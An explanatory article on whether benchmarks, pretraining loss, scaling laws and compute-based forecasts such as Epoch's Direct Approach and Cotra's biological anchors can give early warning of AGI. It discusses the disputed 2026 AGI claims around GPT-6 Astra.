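# Benchmarks and Scaling Laws as Signs of Approaching AGI

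## What AGI, benchmarks and early signals mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the range of mental work, unlike a chess program or a translation tool, which matches them at one task. Researchers track progress toward AGI mainly with benchmarks and scaling laws. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate an AI system's performance to its size and to the data and computing power used to train it. People disagree about whether these measurements can show that AGI is near, partly because they disagree about what would count as AGI.

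Predictions of AGI are older than the term. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who came up with it independently in 2001 for the title of a book. Neither Minsky's list nor the book's title included a way to measure progress.

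### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." This was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

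The AGI Society, a research association, found in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. It then compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. Nobody had tested Astra directly on some of them. For Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, the Society's table lists only "prior GPT evidence". The available scores varied widely. Astra got 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office work.

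The Society also considered Astra's record separately from that of other OpenAI systems. Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalized and checked it. This result is good evidence of what OpenAI can build, but weaker evidence that Astra is AGI.

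OpenAI's leaders disagreed about whether the company had reached AGI. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site about why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI, reports three answers from them in ten days. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company was not quite there but would have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said it was 80% of the way there. Brockman had already welcomed everyone to the new era.

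### Four definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To measure this, someone would have to list the jobs people do, weight them by what employers pay, and find out which ones the system, working unsupervised, does better than people. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a more practical test. An AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer decides to hire it. Once AI can pass this test in half of all jobs, weighted by money, Mann would say that "transformative AI", his preferred term, is here.

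Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that "humans" in company definitions of this kind could mean the best person at a task, a person picked at random, or an average. The standard an AI must meet differs greatly depending on which is meant.

*Levels of AGI*, a framework Google DeepMind presented in 2023, replaces a single threshold for AGI with grades for performance (how well a system does compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do). A chess engine ranks at the top for performance but near the bottom for generality. Grading a system therefore requires a sample of tasks broad enough to represent mental work as a whole, with human scores on every task. Fletcher and Khan observe that the framework leaves open which tasks should count and how to sample them.

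Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, take their list of tasks from psychology. They divide human cognition into ten faculties and would compare a system's score on each with the spread of human scores. They want to report the faculties separately because a system with a serious weakness in even one will probably fail at some things that most people can do, and an average would hide that weakness.

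François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, argued in 2019 that skill is the wrong thing to measure. With enough data or tuning, a developer can make a system skilled at a known task, so a high score is little evidence of how the system would handle a new one. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. To test for it, an evaluator needs tasks that nobody could have prepared the system for, and must measure how much experience the system needs before it can do them.

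The same machine can be AGI under one of these definitions and far from it under another. An office system trained on the records of millions of working days would be AGI by OpenAI's charter if, unsupervised, it beat professionals at jobs that account for 60% of all wages. If it needed fifty thousand rounds to learn a newly invented card game that a person plays sensibly after five, it would be nowhere near AGI by Chollet's definition. Suppose it also outscored 80% of people on nine of the ten faculties but only 10% of people on learning. Its average would be 73, well above the human median, but its profile would have the kind of gap that Burnell and colleagues are looking for. Under *Levels of AGI*, its grade would depend on how many of the sampled tasks involve learning something new.

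A company that chooses the definition of AGI partly determines whether it has reached AGI. The essay on 虎嗅网 notes that the leading definitions all come from people who are building the systems. Their definitions may still be sound, since the builders know the systems best, but readers have reason to ask which measurement would have proved any given announcement false.

### How developers train and test a model

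A model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large number of adjustable values that are set during training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text over an enormous collection of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the values to reduce its errors. Reinforcement learning usually comes next, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens behavior that earned a good score. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls that Turing sketched this idea in 1950, when he proposed building a "child machine" and having a teacher educate it with rewards and punishments.

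Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Companies do not always publish it. For Astra, OpenAI gave the number of chips, more than 100,000, but compute also depends on how fast the chips are and how long they run.

A benchmark score means little without a human baseline, which is how well people do on the same tasks. The baseline is only as informative as the description of the people tested, because the same model looks worse against specialists than against a representative sample of adults. Burnell and colleagues propose using a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the AI.

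Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI-3 test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra at its highest effort setting scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with another. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, harness included, because that is what people use. They accept that this has an odd consequence, a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

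A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. On its *GPT-6 Astra* page, OpenAI describes FrontierMath Tier 4 as saturated. Astra scores 98%, so even a far better successor could gain at most two percentage points.

### What an early signal has to do

An early signal is a measurement that reliably changes long enough before AGI arrives for people to act on it. It is hard for a measurement to be both reliable and early, because the measures closest to a definition of AGI are the most trustworthy but tend to change last.

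OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, for example, once said that Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared AGI. In 2023 the companies added a second trigger, based on profits of around $100 billion, and in April 2026 they replaced both triggers with fixed dates. Profits come only after a product has been built and sold, so a company could have AGI for years before its accounts showed it. Mann's hiring test also comes too late to serve as a warning, because by the time AI can pass it for half of all paid work, what people wanted to be warned about has already happened.

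Chess has the opposite problem, because it gave a signal that was certainly early but carried little information about anything beyond chess. Some people once expected that a computer champion would require progress toward AGI, but IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with a method highly specific to the game.

### The argument that no alarm will sound

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that nobody should wait for a clear signal. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky thinks the students were less afraid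 of fire than of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving the room becomes socially safe.

He argues that there will be signs of approaching AGI but no clear warning. Even the experts closest to a technology have badly misjudged how soon it would arrive. In 1901, Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped build the first airplane. Progress also depends on what the best-informed people know, and most observers are not among them. Researchers judge how far away AGI is by how hard their work feels with current tools, although those tools keep improving.

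Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. He reasons that if they could not say what was impossible in two years, they had little basis for their confidence about decades.

He also cites a survey in which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming workers in every occupation within 121 years, while others, asked about every *task*, gave the same odds within 44 years. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as a reader of the essay pointed out, the first group had just answered questions about progressively harder occupations, which may have pushed their last answer later.

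Yudkowsky argues that signs of approaching AGI will always be open to dispute, or in his words, "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable". When AI reaches a milestone, the task may turn out to have been easier than people thought, as chess did. He writes that if we could watch a thousand Earths develop AI, we might learn that a computer Go champion reliably precedes AGI by ten years. But we have only one Earth and no past arrival of AGI to compare with, so we can't tell how long before AGI a given milestone comes.

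The disputes of September 2026 are consistent with this prediction, but they would also be consistent with AGI still being far away. The essay on 虎嗅网 argues that AGI has not arrived, because the dispute would be over if it had. If Yudkowsky is right, this inference fails, because people will still be disagreeing about AGI at the very end.

One response is to decide beforehand which achievements would count as signs of AGI. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni has proposed watching for "canaries", achievements that would warn of AGI as the birds once warned miners of gas. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay suggested asking researchers to commit in advance to what would alarm them and how much notice it would give. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have listed ten very different tasks, and they count success at eight of them as strong evidence of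 generality.

Choosing a milestone in advance makes it harder to explain a result away afterwards, but it doesn't guarantee that the milestone is a good one. "An AI publishes a book" would have been a poor choice, since a program called Racter did so in 1984, largely as a curiosity. The Marcus–Brundage list may be too demanding. Forrester argues in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that several of its tasks look more like superintelligence. Even a well-chosen milestone may not give any warning. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, objects that canaries help only if there is ample time between their collapse and AGI.

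Yudkowsky seems right that no measurement will force everyone to agree that AGI is near. But he allows that there may be early signs, and some signs are more informative than others. Four questions help identify the more informative ones.

- Does the measure track generality? Fletcher and Khan note that benchmarks mostly test "closed worlds", with clear tasks and known answers, while AGI implies coping when goals conflict and information is missing. The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts, in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree*, that any single test could ever cover the "general" in AGI.
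- How early does it move? A measure that rises years ahead of useful abilities gives time to act, provided that the gap is fairly steady. Since nobody has seen AGI arrive, the gap can only be checked against lesser abilities that have.
- How high is its ceiling? If systems can reach the maximum score while still well short of AGI, the measure goes blank for the last part of the journey, when it would matter most.
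- How easily can developers game it? They can train on the questions, tune a system to the format, or report only the harness that scores best. Burnell and colleagues recommend secret test questions and outside auditors for this reason.

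## Scaling laws for training, and AGI estimates built on them

Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers can measure it during training, well before anyone can test the finished system at a job, which makes it a natural candidate for an early signal of AGI. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss is the average of this value over all the tokens in a text that the model did not see in training.

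If a model gives the right token a probability of 1, its loss on that token is zero. At a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69, and at one tenth it is 2.30. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity. An average loss of 1.94 is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely tokens, because e^1.94 is about 7.

### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Most scaling laws build on the power law, y = ax^k, in which multiplying x by ten always multiplies y by 10^k. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, report that early studies of vision, language and audio models found exponents between −0.07 and −0.35. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the error by about 15% with an exponent of −0.07 and by about 55% with an exponent of −0.35.

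In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a language model's loss follows power laws in the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the amount of training text, and the training compute. They advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. By their fit, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use less than twice as much text.

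Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind arrived at different advice. They trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data.
- A and α determine how much a limited model size adds to the loss, and how fast that addition shrinks as N grows.
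- B and β do the same for a limited amount of data.

Their published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla, the model that gave the formula its nickname, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Chinchilla needed roughly 5.9 × 10^23 operations. Its size term is 0.083 and its data term is 0.163, so the formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

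With ten times the compute, the developer would make the model and the data each 3.16 times larger, since Hoffmann and colleagues advised growing them about equally. The two terms would shrink to 0.056 and 0.118, and the predicted loss would fall by 0.07, to about 1.86.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces the disagreement between the two recipes mainly to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. They left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, and they worked with small models, where embeddings make up a large share of the total. The paper used Hoffmann's formula to simulate models of the sizes Kaplan's team had used, removed the embeddings from the count, and got a slope close to Kaplan's. Training runs with tiny models gave the same result. In that range, a power law fits the relationship well but is only an approximation, so extending it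 to larger models gives misleading predictions.

### How firm the coefficients are

Hoffmann's coefficients have needed correction too. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, refitted the formula to 240 of the original data points. A rose from 406.4 to 482, B from 410.7 to 2,085 (with a standard error of almost 1,300), and E from 1.69 to 1.82.

Part of the trouble was rounding. The replication found more exact coefficients in comments that Hoffmann's team had left in their paper's source file, where β is 0.2849 rather than 0.28. They lower Chinchilla's predicted loss from 1.94 to 1.92. That loss is only about 0.25 above E, so the rounding error is about a twelfth of what scaling could still remove.

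The fit also depends on which training runs are included. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) fitted the same formula to larger and larger sets of runs, including some with extreme amounts of data per parameter. Fits that used only typical runs overestimated the benefit of additional data. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), which refits 245 reconstructed Chinchilla points, leaves out the runs with the least data because they had not yet settled onto the power law. The cutoff has to exclude enough of these runs to avoid distorting the fit without discarding good data.

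Formulas that fit existing training runs well can differ in how accurately they predict the loss of larger models. *Skaling* (2026) compares Hoffmann's formula with a new one on a large public set of training runs. Both account for more than 99% of the variation in loss, but on models larger than those used for fitting, the error of Hoffmann's formula was about three times that of the new one.

This means that E, the floor on loss, is uncertain by more than 0.1, though it doesn't undermine the basic finding that loss falls smoothly with scale. One well-known way of estimating when AGI will arrive depends on the value of E.

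### The Direct Approach: from loss to a length of text

In 2023 the research group Epoch AI published a method called the Direct Approach. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposes finding the compute at which a model could imitate human work so well that a trained expert couldn't tell the difference over a long stretch. If nobody can distinguish an AI's research papers from a scientist's, the AI can do whatever is needed to write those papers.

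*A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* explains why the target has to be slightly above E. Under certain assumptions, E is the entropy of human text, meaning the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor. Human level must be above E because the formula reaches E only with infinite compute.

How small depends on how much text the judge gets to read. Imagine an ideal judge who starts with even odds on whether a person or a model wrote a passage. For each token, this judge knows the probability p that a person would write it and the probability q that the model would. Every token multiplies the odds in favor of a person by p/q, so it adds ln(p/q) to the logarithm of the odds. When a person did write the passage, the average of −ln q is the model's loss, L, and the average of −ln p is the entropy, E. The judge therefore gains L − E of evidence per token on average.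 Reaching odds of K to 1 takes about

n = ln K / (L − E) tokens.

For odds of 100 to 1, ln K is 4.61. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 0.247 above E, so the judge needs about 19 tokens, about the length of a short sentence. With ten times the compute, the gap shrinks to 0.175 and the judge needs about 26 tokens.

*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* states the general rule that halving the part of the loss above E doubles how long the model survives. If a developer splits compute C optimally between model size and data, both terms shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the published exponents, this is C^(−0.154), so each halving takes about 90 times the compute.

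For a scientific paper of 7,000 tokens, keeping the ideal judge below 100 to 1 throughout would require shrinking the gap to 0.00066. That would take more than 10^40 operations, which nobody will ever run. A human expert, however, is a much worse judge than the ideal one. If the expert needs 50 times as much text to become equally sure, a gap of 0.033 is small enough, and the requirement drops to between 10^29 and 10^30 operations. The estimate therefore changes by eleven orders of magnitude because of a guess about how well human readers judge text.

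Uncertainty about E causes a similar problem. A model with a measured loss of 2.00 is 0.31 above the original floor but only 0.18 above the corrected one. The ideal judge would distinguish it from a human writer after 15 tokens using the original floor and 25 using the corrected one. A reader of *A proposed method for forecasting AI* objected that the floor need not be related to human text or human ability, because it is only the loss that one architecture, trained one way, approaches on one dataset. The replication supports at least part of this objection, because the estimate of E changed between 2022 and 2024 while the entropy of human writing did not.

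*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) identifies the two assumptions that matter most to the estimate. The first is that being indistinguishable from an expert is sufficient, though not necessary, for having the expert's ability. The second is that scaling laws will continue to hold. Barnett and Besiroglu present their result as an upper bound because an AI might learn to do science with far less compute than it needs to imitate scientists perfectly.

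### Biological anchors: from a brain to a date

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, based its compute requirement on biology. Her central estimate was that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 operations per second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so learning up to adulthood would take about 10^24 operations. At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed around 10^41 operations. She gave most weight to estimates in between. For several of these, she used scaling laws to estimate how much training a neural network about as powerful as a brain would need.

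Cotra then turned the requirement into a date. She assumed that better algorithms would lower the requirement each year, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets would raise the amount of compute a developer could afford. AI that transforms the economy becomes feasible when a developer can afford the required compute.

In an example with invented numbers, training an AGI would take 10^30 operations with today's methods, and the largest affordable training run is 10^26. Affordable compute grows fourfold each year, and better algorithms divide the requirement by 2.5 each year. Together they shrink the gap by a factor of ten a year, so it closes after four years. If algorithms instead divide the requirement by ten each year, the gap closes after about two and a half years.

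Cotra's median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to around 2040. Epoch's model, at its default settings, gave a median of about 2033. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied both forecasts, noted that they are closer than they first appear.

None of these dates has arrived, so none has been proved wrong. Cotra moved the forecast ten years earlier after only two years, which suggests that the original was too late. The individual anchors have done less well than the general method. Developers trained models with more than 10^24 operations in the early 2020s without getting AGI, so as much computation as a brain does in a lifetime was not enough with the methods of the time. The Direct Approach is harder to judge because it gives an upper bound. If AGI arrives with far less compute than the bound, the bound will have been correct but will have given no useful warning.

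### What a falling loss leaves out

Both methods assume that a model will have general ability once it reaches a certain level of prediction or compute. But average loss is a poor guide to particular abilities. Suppose a page of 1,000 tokens sets out an engineering problem, and the last token is the answer. A model that can't solve the problem gives the right answer a probability of 1%, and a model that can gives it 90%. This difference lowers the loss on that token by 4.5, but lowers the average over the page by only 0.0045. A model could gain as much by getting slightly better at predicting commas. Two models with the same average loss can therefore differ in whether they can do engineering at all.

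Imitating human text is also an odd standard for intelligence. It can require more than human ability, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. An author can easily multiply two large primes and print the product followed by the factors, but a model that predicts the factors from the product has to solve a hard problem. A system can also prove theorems while writing in a way that no person would. By Hoffmann's formula, the ideal judge would need about 42 tokens to tell the output of a model trained with 10^26 operations from human text, and that number reflects style as much as ability.

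Rushing and Gomez-Lavin go further and question whether the link between loss and intelligence is a scientific claim. They separate two versions of the scaling hypothesis. In the weak version, loss falls as a power law of compute. This is testable, because the curve might flatten, but they consider it uninteresting by itself. In the strong version, which they do find interesting, new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge as loss falls. Its defenders don't specify which abilities will appear or when, so if a larger model gains no new ability, they can always say that the next one will. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin conclude that the strong version can't be falsified as it stands.

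Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also raise a measurement problem. Tests of human intelligence work partly because people who do well on one tend to do well on others, and nobody has shown that the same pattern holds for machines. For this reason, they consider the IQ of 150 that some commentators gave GPT-4 meaningless.

The best-known reply comes from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. He argued that to predict the next token well enough, a model must capture the reality that produced the text. For example, to predict the culprit's name at the end of a detective story, it must work out who committed the crime. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin acknowledge some evidence for this. Researchers found that a model trained on the moves of the board game Othello had built an internal representation of the board that affected its play. The finding makes it plausible that lower loss brings more understanding,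 but it doesn't show which abilities will come next.

Jakub Pachocki, who now has Sutskever's old job, has come closer to a testable claim. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI's varied techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large dataset, and it proposes loss as a shared measure of progress. In a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss on OpenAI's test text falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, though he says he doesn't know what they will be.

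The test may come soon. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have released. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in under three months and to 0.68 in about four.

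That rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI struggled for two years to train larger models, then fixed the problem and applied the research it had saved up in that time all at once. The steep stretch would then reflect OpenAI catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but notes that OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text.

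Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's criticism applies only partly to Pachocki. He has named a level of loss in advance, which is more than supporters of the strong hypothesis usually do. But "transformative" is so vague that almost any impressive new model could qualify. He could fix this by publishing a list of tasks that current models fail and saying which ones he expects new models to solve within the window. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment on the OpenAI chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, which seems accurate.

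### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Pretraining loss has another limitation, which has grown since 2024. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he has published figures that show how much it can miss. The table combines loss with scores on Anthropic's capability index, a single number estimated from many benchmarks, as 机器之心 reports them.

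| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's models gained 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while their loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 despite having a clearly lower loss, so ranking the two by loss alone would have put them in the wrong order.

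The two companies' losses can't be compared because the companies use different test texts. Davidmanheim also notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token without any gain in ability.

Reinforcement learning has scaling curves of its own, with a different shape. In 2025 Devvrit Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time on training runs and fitted an S-shaped curve:

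R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the share of held-out test problems that the model solves, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. R₀ is the share it solved before that training, and R_max is the share it would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. With B equal to 1, a developer who uses nine times C_mid gets 90% of the possible gain. Curves fitted to the early part of a run predicted the rest well, in one case up to 100,000 hours of chip time.

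This curve helps a developer decide whether to continue a run. It is seriously limited as a guide to how near AGI is, because R_max is a ceiling for one training recipe on one kind of problem. Khatri and colleagues found that different recipes have different ceilings, so a flattening curve may show only that the developer needs a better recipe or harder problems.

Developers can also use more compute when a model answers. In 2024 OpenAI showed that its o1 model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose steadily each time the company multiplied the compute used per answer. A simple way to use more compute is to let the model try many times. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance.

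For a single problem, the chance of failing all k attempts falls exponentially with k. Across a benchmark, researchers had instead seen a power law, in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate shrinks in proportion to k^(−b). Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues explained the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). A benchmark contains a few problems that the model almost never solves on a given attempt, and these account for most of the remaining failures once it has solved the rest. The curve therefore depends on the mix of problems as well as on the model. Extra attempts help only if something can pick out the correct answer, which is easy for a computer-checked proof and hard for a business plan.

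These newer ways of using compute appear to have had large effects. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in Epoch's own capability index sped up at roughly the same time as reasoning models rose and the focus on reinforcement learning increased. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist looks at companies separately and finds that OpenAI's rate of improvement doubled once, in mid-to-late 2024, and Anthropic's doubled once, in late 2025. He suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later, caused both jumps. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't rule out other causes, such as AI tools speeding up the research.

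### Compute as an indicator after 2026

Progress in algorithms lets a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured this by combining typical model designs and typical public training data from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained the combinations with up to 10^19 operations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose by a factor of about 44 over six years, nearly doubling every year.

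That may understate the gains at the frontier, because 10^19 operations is ten million times less than 10^26. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some innovations do little or even harm in small models but help more as training compute grows. In his made-up example, a design that saves 10% at 10^20 operations makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. The rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the scale at which it is measured, so a forecaster can't plug a single rate into a model like Cotra's.

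On 4 December 2026, Kaplan said that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10^26 operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). He attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, which has contributed more than compute to the growth in capability. According to 机器之心, he also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run.

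The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). But it covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. The statement therefore does not settle how much compute the best Claude models took. It does show that outsiders had been overestimating the compute used for a typical one, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

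Laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 training operations to define frontier models. McCandlish warns that this threshold can miss capable systems, and since June Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10^25. A lower threshold would cover more models today, but it would also become outdated if efficiency keeps improving.

The same problem affects any estimate of AGI that starts from a compute requirement. In the invented example above, faster progress in algorithms cut the time to the crossing from four years to two and a half, with no change in chips or budgets. An outside observer can estimate how many chips a company has but can't easily see how much each operation accomplishes, which now seems more important.

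Within a single training recipe, more compute still lowers loss along a predictable curve. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A company's total computing capacity may therefore be a better sign of how quickly its models will improve than the size of its largest training run, though capacity alone is not enough to predict when AGI will arrive.

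## Predicting test scores from the size of a training run

A developer can't tell from a forecast of loss whether a model will write working programs or answer questions about chemistry. Researchers call a model's score on tasks like these a downstream score. If they could forecast these scores as well as they forecast loss, they would have a useful early signal of AGI.

Loss is a weak guide to scores when the models come from different developers. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text. They compared this ranking with the models' scores on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, professional knowledge and programming. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order.

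### Two routes from compute to a score

In the traditional method, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes it, researchers fit one curve from training compute to loss and another from loss to the benchmark score. Meta used this method for its Llama 3 models, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its researchers trained small models using between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations and measured the probability each one gave to a benchmark's correct answers. They related this probability to compute, then fitted an S-shaped curve from the probability to the score. An S shape suits a multiple-choice test because weak models score about as well as guessing and no model can score above 100%. For the second curve, the team also included its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small ones.

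Either step can introduce an error. Suppose a drop of 0.1 in loss adds 20 points to the score on the steepest part of the S-curve. If the forecast of loss is wrong by 0.02, the predicted score will be wrong by 4 points even if the S-curve is perfect.

The direct method predicts scores from compute without using loss. OpenAI used it in 2023 to predict GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models that used as little as a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI forecast the mean log pass rate (the logarithm of the share of attempts that pass, averaged over the problems), according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025).

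The mean log pass rate can differ a lot from the average pass rate, which is the score people usually quote. If a model passes one problem 81% of the time and another 1% of the time, its average pass rate is 41%. Its mean log pass rate corresponds to only 9%, because taking logarithms gives heavy weight to the problem that the model nearly always fails. OpenAI also found that performance on an individual problem could get worse with scale while the average across problems improved smoothly.

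### Tasks that do not follow the loss

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often scores follow loss closely enough to forecast. They went back to 46 tasks on which Samir Gadre and colleagues had tested models of different sizes. In the best case, the results fit a formula such as

y = a·exp(c·x) + b

Here y is the score, x is the loss on a validation text (text held out from training), and the other letters are constants fitted to each task. Plotting y against exp(c·x) gives a straight line, which a forecaster can extend to larger models.

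Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably in this way. Lourie and his co-authors sorted the other 28 into five groups:

- On inverse tasks, scores fall as models improve at predicting text.
- On nonmonotonic tasks, scores change direction, for example by falling and then recovering.
- On noisy tasks, scores improve overall but scatter too widely for a good forecast.
- On trendless tasks, scores show no clear relationship to loss.
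- On breakthrough tasks, scores stay low and then climb steeply.

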